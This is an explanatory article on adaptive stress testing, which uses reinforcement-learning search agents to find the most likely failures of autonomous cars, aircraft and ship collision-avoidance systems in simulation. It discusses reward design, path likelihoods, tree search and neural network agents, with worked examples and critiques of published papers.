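# Adaptive stress testing of learned decision systems, with a fraud-detection example

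## What adaptive stress testing looks for

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method for finding failures of a decision-making system in simulation. The system may be a driving program, an aircraft collision warning device or a credit card fraud detector. A learning algorithm controls the uncertain parts of the simulated environment, such as wind gusts, sensor errors or other people's movements, and searches for the most likely sequence of these events that ends in a failure.

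Systems that reach this kind of testing are usually mature, so they seldom fail. Suppose a driving program hits a pedestrian in one of every million simulated approaches to a crosswalk. A tester who chooses the pedestrian's behaviour at random will need a million runs, on average, to see one collision, and about three million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses an adversary to find failures instead of relying on chance, and it ranks those failures with a probability model. The ranking matters because an unrestricted adversary can nearly always force a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into one's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that collision, so an engineer learns very little from it. AST therefore ranks a crash that takes only ordinary clumsiness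 above one that requires another driver to crash on purpose.

### A car at a crosswalk

The method's terms are easiest to follow in a deliberately simple example from *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019). A self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crosswalk on a two-lane road with no other traffic.

The driving program is the system under test, the system whose failures the tester wants to find. Koren and colleagues used a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule for staying in lane and following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. Their version drives at 25 miles per hour on an open road and treats the closest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to follow, which makes the car stop at the crosswalk. It ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb. They knew this was unsafe but left it in because their aim was to evaluate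 the testing method.

The environment is everything the program has to deal with, including the road, the pedestrians and the errors of the car's own sensors. A disturbance is anything uncertain in the environment that the learning algorithm, called the search agent, may set. At the crosswalk, it is six numbers for each pedestrian at each time step. Two are the pedestrian's forward and sideways acceleration, which let the search agent make someone speed up or turn. The other four are errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.

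The disturbance model is the probability distribution of disturbances in a given state. Testers can build one from expert knowledge or fit it to data. Koren and colleagues used bell curves centred on zero, so the most likely pedestrian walks straight on at a steady pace and the most likely measurement is exact. They acknowledged that a real pedestrian's movements might also depend on where the car is or how much attention the pedestrian is paying. AST always judges which failures are "most likely" by the disturbance model, so if the model is wrong about pedestrians, the ranking of failures will be wrong too.

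A failure event is whatever outcome the tester has defined as a failure, here any collision between the car and a pedestrian. A failure path is a sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure event. Its path likelihood is a product with one factor for each time step:

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ)

where xₜ is the disturbance at time t, sₜ is the state of the simulation at that time and p is the disturbance model. Multiplying in this way assumes that the disturbances at different times are independent once the state is given. For continuous quantities such as acceleration, the factors are probability densities rather than probabilities.

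The product makes it possible to compare paths whose likelihoods are hard to judge by eye. On a bell curve, the density three standard deviations from the mean is about 1/90 of the density at the mean, so a path with one deviation of that size and no others is about 1/90 as likely as a path with none. A path with ten deviations of one standard deviation each is about 1/150 as likely. The path with the single large deviation is therefore the more likely of the two, though many people would guess the opposite.

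Koren and colleagues ran the search from several starting positions and found collisions, some much more useful than others. When one pedestrian started close to the road, the search produced a path in which the pedestrian walked out and then turned towards the car. When the pedestrian started two metres further back, hardly any disturbance was needed. The pedestrian simply kept walking, and the car, which did not react until the pedestrian was in the road, had too little time to respond. That failure suggests making the program monitor the area beyond the kerb. The collision with the pedestrian who turned towards the car suggests no repair, and neither do those in a version with two pedestrians, which Koren and colleagues also blamed on the pedestrians.

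Even with a probability model, the search can return failures that the designer can ignore. The most likely collision from a given starting point may still be the pedestrian's fault. Koren and colleagues proposed counting a collision as a failure only when the car is responsible. This requires a formal definition of responsibility on the road, which they left for later work.

### Three tasks in black-box testing

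AST belongs to a family of techniques that treat the system under test as a black box, which means that the tester does not know its inner workings or finds them too complex to reason about. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, divide the work of such techniques into three tasks. (A cyber-physical system is one in which software and physical machinery interact over time, such as a car or an aircraft.)

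- Falsification is the search for any path that ends in a failure event. One collision is enough, however odd.
- Most likely failure analysis is the search for the failure path with the highest path likelihood. This is the task of AST.
- Failure probability estimation is the calculation of how often the system fails when the disturbances follow the disturbance model. The answer is a number and not a path.

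Suppose that only three paths at the crosswalk end in a collision, with probabilities of 5, 3 and 1 in a million. Falsification succeeds if it finds any of them. Most-likely failure analysis succeeds only if it finds the one with probability 5 in a million. The failure probability is the sum of all three, 9 in a million. A realistic simulation has too many failure paths to list, and estimating their total probability usually requires other algorithms.

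In falsification too, finding even one failure can be very hard when the tested controller is well trained, according to *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*. That paper recasts the search as planning a route for a larger system wrapped around the tested one. Lee and colleagues point out that many falsification algorithms minimise robustness, a score for how far a run stays from breaking the requirement, which turns negative once the run breaks it. These algorithms therefore search for the most flagrant violation, while AST searches for the most probable one. AST does not grade failures by severity, so a gentle bump and a crash at full speed count equally if both meet the tester's definition of failure. A tester who cares mainly about serious crashes has to write that into the definition.

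### Formal verification and random simulation

Formal verification can show that a system is free of failures, which none of these tasks can do. It attempts to prove that a mathematical model of the system satisfies a requirement under every condition in a specified range. In model checking, a program checks all the states and paths of the model. In automated theorem proving, a program looks for a logical derivation of the requirement, but failing to find one does not settle whether the requirement holds. Some of these techniques also produce a counterexample when the requirement does not hold.

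Exhaustive verification scales poorly because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of time steps, and continuous quantities such as speed and distance make the problem worse. Lee and colleagues note that engineers therefore often simplify the model or check only parts of the system, in which case the proof covers only the simplified model or those parts. Corso and colleagues observed that programs could verify properties of small neural networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off for ships, placing simulation at the scalable end of a spectrum and formal verification at the exhaustive end. They add that a ship's subsystems may come from different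 suppliers, who deliver compiled models to protect their designs. An outside tester then can't see the internal details that a proof would require.

Random simulation, often called Monte Carlo simulation, scales well and needs only a simulator and a disturbance model. If no failures occur, the number of runs also limits how high the failure probability could plausibly be. If the true failure probability were at least p₀, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent runs would be at most (1 − p₀)ᴺ. About 3,000 runs without a failure are therefore enough to reject a failure probability of one in a thousand at the 5% level. Corso and colleagues use a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which is much looser here and would require about 1.8 million runs for the same conclusion. With either bound, the number of runs needed grows quickly as the failure probability to be ruled out gets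 smaller, and the tester may finish without a single failure to study.

Guided testing finds failures at a higher rate than random testing. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) reports this result across three environments, with a budget of 150,000 test cases, for a tester that learned to predict which situations were critical. But a guided search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because its runs are not a random sample of the situations the system will face. The system may be safe, or the algorithm may have searched in the wrong places. The Stanford AI Lab, in an introduction to black-box methods, said this problem needs more research.

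### Origins of the method

AST began with aircraft. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) presented *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* at an avionics conference in Prague that September. They used AST to look for near mid-air collisions in simulations of a prototype collision avoidance system, and it was better than random simulation at finding these events and at finding likely ones. Koren and colleagues applied the method to cars in the crosswalk study, presented at a conference in 2018. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues published the longer account in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020, and Corso and colleagues published their survey there in October 2021. AdaStress, an open-source package for the method, has documentation on JuliaHub.

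*Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) is a later textbook by Sydney Katz and three of the survey's authors. The MIT Press edition has a publication date of 10 November 2026, but a free electronic version was already in circulation in July 2025, when a talk at JuliaCon (2025), a conference on the Julia programming language, demonstrated some of the book's algorithms on two aircraft. Penguin Random House's description lists falsification, failure probability estimation and formal methods among the book's subjects, and finance and healthcare among its fields of application. In Stanford's *Project 1*, the first project in a university course on validation, students search efficiently for the most likely failure in three different systems.

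Sitorus and colleagues tested a ship's collision avoidance system by giving a search agent control of several other vessels. The trained agent remained effective when they switched to another version of the system.

### The search as a series of decisions

Failure paths are long. Koren and colleagues needed up to 100 time steps to cover the crosswalk encounter. If the search agent could choose from only ten disturbances at each step, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ paths, far too many to try. AST makes the search manageable by choosing the path one step at a time and learning from earlier attempts which steps are promising.

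The mathematical framework for this is the Markov decision process. At each time step, an agent is in a state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The process then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. This is called the Markov property. A single run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Some versions include a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Lee and colleagues set it to 1 because every step of a failure path should count equally toward the path's likelihood.

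A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Reinforcement learning algorithms look for the best policy by trial and error. They run an episode, record the rewards, adjust the choices and run another. Many of them estimate the value of each action in each state, which is the expected return from taking that action and choosing optimally afterwards. These algorithms only need to be able to run the simulation, so they can be used on a black box without equations for how it works.

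In AST, the search agent's actions are the disturbances. The driving program also makes decisions, but it is part of the search agent's environment, like the road. The state covers the whole simulation, including the car. Because the search agent sets everything that would otherwise be random, the same sequence of disturbances always produces the same run, so an engineer can replay a failure exactly and see where the driving program went wrong.

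The framework fits less well when the search agent cannot observe part of the simulator's state, as in the ship simulation of Sitorus and colleagues. The agent then has to infer the hidden part from the history of the run, and they gave theirs a form of memory to do this. Whether or not part of the state is hidden, the agent only maximizes reward, so it will find likely failures only if the tester chooses a reward that is highest for those failures.

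## From the most likely failure to a reward

AST looks for the failure path with the highest path likelihood. This means choosing the disturbances x₀, x₁, …, xₙ to maximise the product of the factors p(xₜ | sₜ), provided that the simulation is in a failure state after xₙ. A run stops at its first failure, so n can differ from path to path. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, describe the solution as the mode, or highest point, of the failure distribution, which is the distribution of disturbance paths given that a failure occurs.

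A reinforcement learning algorithm can't optimize this goal directly. It maximizes a sum of rewards, but the goal is a product of likelihoods, and the algorithm has no separate way to enforce a condition on the final state.

Logarithms take care of the multiplication. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log p(x₀ | s₀) + log p(x₁ | s₁) + … + log p(xₙ | sₙ)

Because the logarithm always increases with its argument, the path with the largest product of probabilities also has the largest sum of log-probabilities. The agent can therefore receive log p(xₜ | sₜ) as a reward at each step, and these rewards add up to the log-likelihood of the whole path. Logarithms also avoid numbers too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. A path of 100 steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, but its logarithm is about −921.

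All logarithms here are natural. The agent tries to maximize its total reward, so penalties are negative. The logarithm of a probability is never positive. A disturbance that is certain leaves the reward unchanged, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 reduces it by 4.61.

### Failure bonus and miss distance

The condition on the final state becomes a reward at the end of the run. Lee and colleagues use three terms:

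- R_E, if the run has ended in a failure event;
- −d, if the run has ended without one;
- log p(x | s), at every step before the end.

R_E is a bonus of zero or more that is the same for every failure, so which failure path is best depends only on the log-likelihoods.

The miss distance d measures how close a run without a failure came to failing, and the tester chooses how to define it. If all such runs received the same final reward, the agent could not learn from them how to get closer to a failure. Lee and colleagues say that a suitable miss distance can greatly speed up the search, and that a tester who has none can use a large constant instead.

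The aircraft study defined miss distance as the straight-line distance between two aircraft at their closest approach. It defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Reducing the miss distance usually brings a run nearer to failure, but not always. For example, two aircraft that pass 450 feet apart at the same altitude have had a near mid-air collision, but two that pass with one 150 feet directly above the other have not.

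It also matters when the distance is measured. At the crosswalk, Koren and colleagues used the distance between car and pedestrian at the end of the run. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck and used the smallest distance to another vehicle during the run. If a pedestrian passes just in front of the bumper and then walks on to the far kerb, only the smallest distance shows the near miss.

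### A three-step example

To see how the three terms interact, suppose a system faces up to three disturbances in a row. Each is independently 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The system fails as soon as the disturbances add up to 2 or more. The miss distance d is how far the total falls short of 2, so a run of three zeros has d = 2.

Nine paths end in failure. The most likely is a single 2 at the first step, with a probability of 0.01. The nine probabilities add up to 0.0523, so the path AST searches for accounts for less than a fifth of the total. The table gives the total rewards of four failure paths and two paths without failure, for two sizes of bonus.

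| Path | Outcome | Probability | Log-likelihood | Total if R_E = 0 | Total if R_E = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | failure | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.61 | −1.61 |
| 0, 2 | failure | 0.009 | −4.71 | −4.71 | −1.71 |
| 1, 1 | failure | 0.0081 | −4.82 | −4.82 | −1.82 |
| 0, 1, 2 | failure | 0.00081 | −7.12 | −7.12 | −4.12 |
| 0, 0, 0 | no failure, d = 2 | 0.729 | −0.32 | −2.32 | −2.32 |
| 0, 0, 1 | no failure, d = 1 | 0.0729 | −2.62 | −3.62 | −3.62 |

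With no bonus, the best path is the quiet one, 0, 0, 0. It receives the largest possible miss-distance penalty, but its disturbances are so likely that its total reward is still higher than that of any failure. An agent that maximises this reward perfectly will never make the system fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn more generally that a mature system fails only after unlikely disturbances, so rewarding likely ones can lead the agent away from failures.

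The single 2 scores higher than the quiet path when −4.61 + R_E is greater than −2.32, so the bonus must exceed about 2.29. A bonus of 3 therefore makes the most likely failure the best path overall, but not every failure then scores higher than every run without one. The path 0, 1, 2 scores −4.12 even with the bonus, so an agent that found this failure first would score higher by going back to the quiet path. For all nine failures to score higher than the quiet path, R_E must exceed about 4.80.

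The miss distance, d, gives the agent no useful guidance in this example. Replacing one 0 with a 1 reduces d by 1 but makes the path ten times less likely, which lowers the reward by 2.30. The near miss therefore scores worse than the quiet path, and a larger bonus won't change that because neither path receives it. Getting closer would raise the agent's reward only if the tester multiplied d by more than 2.30.

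### What the reward guarantees

Lee and colleagues do state the condition that the example illustrates, which is that the difference between R_E and −d must be large enough for the agent to look for a failure first and a likely failure second. The required size depends on how likely the best failure is, which the tester doesn't know before the search. If the disturbances have true probabilities, no unsuccessful run can score above zero, so a bonus larger than the best failure's negative log-likelihood is always enough. That threshold is 13.8 for a failure path with a probability of one in a million and 27.6 for one in a trillion.

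The last step in their derivation of the reward is not valid as written. They start from the correct total, which is the sum of the log-likelihoods plus R_E for a failure or minus d otherwise. They then replace the sum with the product of the likelihoods and leave the other terms unchanged, citing the convexity of the logarithm. But the logarithm is concave, and the relevant property is that it is increasing. That property justifies the replacement only when the other terms are the same for all the paths compared, as they are for two failure paths.

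In the three-step example, the two expressions give different best paths. With R_E = 0, the product version scores the single 2 at 0.01 and the quiet path at 0.729 − 2, or about −1.27, so failure scores higher even without a bonus. The logarithmic version, which the agent receives, scores the quiet path higher. The derivation therefore supports ranking failures by likelihood, but not the claim that maximising the reward always solves the original problem.

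Corso and colleagues avoid choosing a bonus by minimising a cost that equals the ordinary safety cost for a run without failure and the negative of the path likelihood for a run with one. In the example, this cost is at least 1 for any safe run and −0.01 for the single 2, so the most likely failure always has the lowest cost. However, likelihood has no influence until the search finds a failure. Corso and colleagues also give an alternative that may be easier to optimise, which subtracts λ times the path likelihood from the safety cost of every run, but λ must be tuned. If the safety cost is the miss distance, the quiet path again has the lowest cost in the example once λ exceeds about 2.78.

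Both costs depend on the complete path, while Lee and colleagues' reward gives the agent information at each step. Such information is not available in some problems. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) uses an episodic reward, given only at the end of a run, and counts a failure's severity as well as its likelihood.

When paths are ranked by probability, stopping the run at the first failure favours short paths. In the table, the path 0, 2 is the same as the path 2 except that the disturbance arrives one step later. That one-step delay reduces the probability from 0.01 to 0.009, and a second reduces it to 0.0081. The 0.01 is a genuine probability, but it covers everything that could have happened after the failure. If the simulation always ran for three steps, the paths 2, 0, 0 and 0, 2, 0 and 0, 0, 2 would each have a probability of 0.0081,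 and the agent would have no reason to prefer an early failure.

### Large penalties and the Mahalanobis distance

Most later work on AST gives a failure no bonus and charges a penalty for ending without one. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, set out the general form. With α and β as positive numbers, the reward is:

- 0, if the run has ended in a failure event;
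- −α − βd, if time has run out without one;
- minus a cost for the disturbance at every other step, which is lower for likelier disturbances.

The term βd is optional, and the tester can also add a further hint at each step. When future rewards are not discounted, a penalty of α and a bonus of R_E = α produce the same ranking, because only the difference between the two outcomes matters. The factor β can make the miss distance count for more than the likelihood lost in reducing it, which was not possible in the three-step example.

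Some of the papers have sign errors in the reward. Koren and Kochenderfer write the step reward in their 2020 paper as −log P, which would give the highest reward to the least likely disturbances, although their text describes the opposite. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) correctly gives it as log P. Some papers also put a minus sign before α and β and then give them negative values, which would turn the penalty into a bonus.

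The 2021 paper sets the penalty for a run without failure to minus infinity. This expresses the original condition exactly, but it makes all unsuccessful runs equally bad, and an algorithm that averages rewards cannot use an infinite one. Koren and colleagues instead used a penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian. The collisions they found scored between −1.7 and −161, so this penalty was easily large enough. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) also recommends very large values of α and β, so that the search finds a failure before it improves the likelihood.

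With an infinite penalty for runs without a failure, even a very unlikely failure scores better than any of those runs, leaving optional hints aside. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer argue that the reward produces this ranking, but no finite penalty can guarantee it when disturbances follow a bell curve. The log-density of a bell curve has no lower limit, so some failure path is always unlikely enough to score below a run without a failure.

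The results of Warner and colleagues suggest that the size of the penalty matters in practice. In their tests, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the agent adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They trained the agent for 300 runs at each of several values of the penalty α. With α = 500, 45% of runs ended in a collision, and with α = 10,000, 96% did. The collisions it found were also much less likely at the higher penalty, with the average log-likelihood falling from about −2,465 to −5,360. These totals are of the same order as the penalties, so the agent was trading likelihood against the penalty. The collision rate did not rise steadily, however. It was 72% at a penalty of 1,000 but only 55% at 5,000, so the results support the general trend better than any particular value.

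Evidence on the miss distance is less clear. Koren and Kochenderfer's 2020 experiments included an easy crosswalk scenario with the distance term and a harder one without it. A neural-network search agent found collisions in the easy scenario but none in the harder one. However, the pedestrian also started two metres further back in the harder scenario, so the lack of collisions can't be attributed to the missing distance term alone.

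Koren and colleagues changed the step reward too. They replaced the log-likelihood with a cost based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance lies from its average in units of standard deviation. When the components of a disturbance are independent, it is

M = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + zₖ²)

where each z is the number of standard deviations by which that component differs from its mean. The step reward at the crosswalk was −log(1 + M). Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, used −M.

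Koren and colleagues call this distance a proxy for probability, and *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), which also changes the reward to avoid repeated or blameless failures, describes it as related to the log probability. For a bell curve the exact relation is

log p = constant − M²/2

The square matters once the agent adds up rewards over several steps. Suppose one path has a single disturbance of three standard deviations, and another has four disturbances of one standard deviation each, at separate steps. Apart from the constant, their log-likelihoods are −4.5 and −2, so the path with four small disturbances is about 12 times as likely. But the path with the single large disturbance gets the higher total under a reward of −M (−3 against −4) and under −log(1 + M) (−1.39 against −2.77). Either reward can therefore lead the search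 to a path that is not the most likely failure.

The crosswalk reward overpenalizes small errors the most. A sensor error of a tenth of a standard deviation at each of 100 steps lowers the log-likelihood by 0.5 but the reward by 9.5. One of Koren and colleagues' search algorithms could not get rid of small sensor errors, and its best collision in the first scenario scored −131, against −71 when they recalculated it without the errors. They concluded that the errors accumulated into a large loss of probability, but part of the gap probably comes from the reward's proxy for log-likelihood.

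The crosswalk experiments also used a discount factor of 0.99 to train the neural-network agent. A penalty at step 50 then counts for about 60% of the same penalty at the start, so the agent can reduce the penalty for an unlikely disturbance by delaying it. Lee and colleagues use a factor of 1, which avoids this distortion.

The Mahalanobis distance has two practical advantages over log-densities. It is zero for an average disturbance, and it has no units, so the scores don't change if the tester measures in feet instead of metres.

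### Densities and probabilities

When disturbances vary continuously, any exact value has a probability of zero. The disturbance model instead gives a density, which is a probability per unit. Multiplying the density by the width of a range, such as accelerations between 0.10 and 0.11 metres per second squared, gives a probability. The density of a path is a product of many such densities. At the crosswalk, each step has six numbers, so a path of 50 steps has a density in 300 dimensions. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the densities they report for aircraft encounters as an unnormalised measure of likelihood.

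A density can be greater than 1, and its logarithm is then positive. With the variances that Koren and colleagues give for one pedestrian, the density of the mean disturbance is nearly 13, and its logarithm is about 2.5. If they had used log-density as the step reward, the agent would have earned about 2.5 for every step in which nothing unusual happened. With early termination, it could then have raised its score by delaying the collision. The simple rule for choosing a bonus also no longer works when rewards are positive, because an uneventful run can score well above zero.

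The density of a path depends on the units of measurement. If the tester records the crosswalk in centimetres instead of metres, each of the six densities at a step becomes 100 times smaller, and the log-density of the step falls by about 27.6. Paths of the same length keep their ranking, but the log-density of a collision after 50 steps falls by about 276 more than that of a collision after 40, so the choice of units alone can decide which collision is the "most likely failure".

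Other changes of variable can alter the ranking even when paths have the same length. Suppose that card payments have a median of $50 and that their natural logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest at $50 on the logarithmic scale and at about $18 on the dollar scale. The two densities describe the same payments and give the same probability of a payment between $40 and $60, but an agent looking for the most likely payment would choose a different amount on each scale.

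The number of time steps is partly the tester's choice as well. Koren and Kochenderfer simulated the same five seconds at the crosswalk with 50 steps in one scenario and 100 in another, and found that one search algorithm gave very similar results once they adjusted for the number of steps. Warner and colleagues point out a related difficulty in their own figures, where the log-likelihood of a random run without a collision covers the whole simulation, but that of a collision found by AST covers only the steps up to the impact.

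Comparisons are safest between paths of the same length, in the same variables and under the same disturbance model. The ratio of their densities then measures how much more likely small variations around one path are, under that model, than equally small variations around the other. It does not measure how often either will happen on the road. Warner and colleagues do not claim to know that frequency for their truck, because they did not fit their disturbance model to a real sensor. They chose it to represent the largest position errors that a safety requirement would allow, so a sensor that meets the requirement should do at least as well as the simulated one.

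## How the search is carried out

The reward scores each run, and a search algorithm decides which runs to try. Most AST studies use either tree search, which records the disturbances it has tried and how well each turned out, or deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose disturbances. Neither is certain to find the most likely failure in a limited number of runs. Both can settle on a local optimum, a run that scores better than similar runs but worse than some quite different run that the search never tried.

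### Monte Carlo tree search

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm best known for its use in programs that play Go. It builds a tree in which each node is a situation in the simulation and each branch is a disturbance. For every branch, the algorithm stores the number of visits and Q, the average reward that runs received from that branch onwards. Each new run starts at the root and goes through four stages.

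1. Selection. At each node s, the algorithm follows the branch x with the highest value of Q(s, x) + c√(log N(s) / N(s, x)). Here N(s) is the number of visits to the node and N(s, x) is the number of those that went down the branch. The square-root term is an exploration bonus, which is large for branches that the algorithm has rarely tried. The tester chooses c.
2. Expansion. When the run reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, the algorithm adds a node for it.
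3. Rollout. From there, the algorithm picks disturbances at random until the run ends.
4. Update. The algorithm goes back over the branches that the run followed and moves each average towards the new result: Q becomes Q + (q − Q)/N, where q is the reward from that branch onwards and N is the branch's number of visits.

Suppose a node has had 100 visits, 95 through disturbance A with an average of −10 and 5 through disturbance B with an average of −12. With c = 1, the two values are −9.78 and −11.04, so the search follows A again. With c = 10, they are −7.80 and −2.40, so the search tries B again.

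The right value of c depends on the size of the rewards. In their 2020 crosswalk tests, Koren and Kochenderfer set c to 100 and subtracted 100,000 from the reward for a run without a collision. One collision in 100 runs then raises a branch's average by about 1,000, while the bonus stays below 400 even for a branch with one visit out of a million. Once one branch has produced a collision, the bonus does little to steer the search to other branches. Using an average for Q is also a weakness, because AST needs only the single best run. With penalties this large, a branch that often leads to unlikely failures gets a higher Q than one that rarely fails but contains the most likely failure.

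When disturbances are continuous, a random draw almost never gives the same acceleration twice, so every branch would have one visit and the averages would be worthless. Progressive widening solves this by letting a node gain a new branch only while it has fewer than k·N^α branches, where N is the number of visits to the node and k and α are settings. Otherwise, the search reuses an existing branch. With k = 10 and α = 0.3, a node can have about 40 branches after 100 visits and about 129 after 5,000.

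The algorithm approaches the best solution in theory as the number of runs grows without limit, but in practice progressive widening can exclude a disturbance that the solution needs. If each draw has a 1% chance of producing the disturbance needed at the root, there is a 27% chance that none of the 129 branches contains it.

### Random seeds in place of disturbances

Some simulators do not let an outside program read or set their state. Lee and colleagues had this problem with aircraft software that came as a compiled program with internal memory. They solved it with random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a simulator's random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers.

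In this version, the search agent picks a seed at each time step instead of a disturbance. The simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model, moves forward one step and returns the likelihood of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred and the miss distance. The agent has no access to the simulator's state, so it identifies each situation by the list of seeds that led there. It can return to a situation by restarting the simulator and replaying the list. This works only if all the randomness in the simulator comes from the generator that the agent controls.

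The best path often turns up during a rollout, but the tree does not store individual rollouts. So Lee and colleagues had the algorithm separately save the highest-scoring list of seeds found so far.

Seeds have no useful order. Seed 4,001 may produce a completely different disturbance from seed 4,000, so the agent can't slightly adjust a good path and can only draw new seeds.

Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel, in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, compared the work of connecting a simulator to the search agent with and without access to the simulator's state. They tested the collision avoidance system of a small passenger ferry in Trondheim, Norway. The system avoids other vessels by changing the ferry's speed but not its course. With full access, the agent set the other vessels' target speeds and headings and the errors in the ferry's tracking of them. The engineers had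 to understand the simulator well enough to supply all the vessels' positions and headings in a form the agent could use, pass each disturbance to the right part of the simulator and calculate its likelihood.

With the state hidden, the tester had to supply only a seed. Whoever built the simulator became responsible for calculating the likelihood and for reporting failures and the miss distance.

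In 50,000 runs of each version, the agent found 4,493 failures (9.0% of runs) with full access to the state and 4,035 (8.1%) with the state hidden. Vatle and colleagues concluded that hiding the state reduces performance only slightly and is easier for testers who do not know the simulator well. They tested one type of encounter and did not compare how likely the failures were, so their results do not show which version is better at finding the most likely failure.

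### Neural networks as search agents

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Koren and colleagues first used this approach for AST in the crosswalk study. Their network took in each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car and produced an average value for each disturbance. The agent drew the disturbances from a bell curve centered on those averages, so it kept trying small variations.

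Training depends on a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, x) = Q(s, x) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the agent's expected return from situation s if it chooses disturbances as usual, and Q(s, x) is its expected return if it first chooses disturbance x. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm estimates the advantages and adjusts the network to make disturbances with a positive advantage more probable. Koren and colleagues used a version that limits how much the policy can change in one update, because a large change based on a few lucky runs can ruin a good policy.

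The network was compared with tree search from three starting arrangements. The car follows a modified Intelligent Driver Model, which is a hand-written rule, so the results are evidence about the search algorithms and not about learned drivers. The table shows how many simulator steps each algorithm used and the reward of the collision it found. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Starting arrangement | Tree search, steps per run | Neural network, steps | Tree search, reward | Tree search, reward without sensor errors | Neural network, reward |
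|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian near the road | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian 2 m further back | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

The network found the better-scoring collision every time, even without the sensor errors that tree search could not remove. Tree search has trouble with small errors because one seed sets every number at a time step. With two pedestrians, a seed that moves one usefully also moves the other arbitrarily. The network can adjust each number separately.

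The evidence on speed is weaker than Koren and colleagues suggest. They report that the network needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did. But they multiplied the average for a single tree search by 100, to reflect the steps needed for confidence in the result. The table above undoes that multiplication. Per run, the network used about 16% as many steps as tree search in the first row and 6% in the last, but 43 times as many in the middle row, where almost any ordinary walk ends in a collision. Even with the multiplication, the network used 43% as many steps in that row, far more than the reported figure of less than 1%. The counts also aren't directly comparable, because the tree search count stopped at a collision in a rollout, while the network's count continued until training settled on a solution.

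### One network for many starting positions

The 2018 network needed access to part of the simulator's state and could search from only one starting position. To test cars that start anywhere between 26 and 44 metres from the crosswalk, a tester would have to choose a few distances and train a separate network for each.

In 2019, Koren and Kochenderfer switched to a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next. Its inputs are the previous disturbance and the starting conditions, so it does not need the simulator's state. Each training run begins from randomly chosen conditions, so the network can apply what it learns from one start to similar ones.

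Five starting conditions varied: two coordinates for the pedestrian, one for the car, and the speed of each. Splitting each range in half gives 32 regions, and the older methods searched from the centre of each region. The find rate is the share of searched starting situations in which the search found a failure. The rewards in this table use a different formula from the 2018 rewards, so they can be compared only with each other.

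| Search method | Find rate | Average reward of collisions | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 21 of 32 (66%) | −193 | −146 |
| 2018 type of network, one per start | 29 of 32 (91%) | −230 | −139 |
| Recurrent network, one per start | 30 of 32 (94%) | −236 | −126 |
| One recurrent network for all starts, at the 32 centres | 25 of 32 (78%) | −148 | −99 |
| The same network, best result from anywhere in each region | 32 of 32 (100%) | −134 | −92 |

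The single network found collisions that were more likely than those the others found, but it found no collision from seven of the 32 centres, compared with two for the separately trained recurrent networks. Its perfect find rate in the last row comes from an easier test, in which it could try many starts in each region and keep the best. The averages also leave out starts where no collision was found, which favours a method that fails on the hardest starts.

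Still, the last row shows a weakness of searching from fixed points. The search that found the best collision did not start from any of the 32 centres, so a tester who searched only from those would have missed it. A finer grid quickly increases the number of searches, since splitting each range into three would require 243.

### When the reward gives no guidance

Tree search and neural networks both need the differences in score between runs to relate to failure. Without a miss distance, which measures how close a run came to failure, runs that don't end in failure differ in score only by how likely their disturbances were, which doesn't help the agent find failures.

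Video games pose the same problem. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to complete several tasks before earning any points, and random play may never get that far. An algorithm called Go-Explore set new records in the game by saving promising situations, returning to them and exploring from there.

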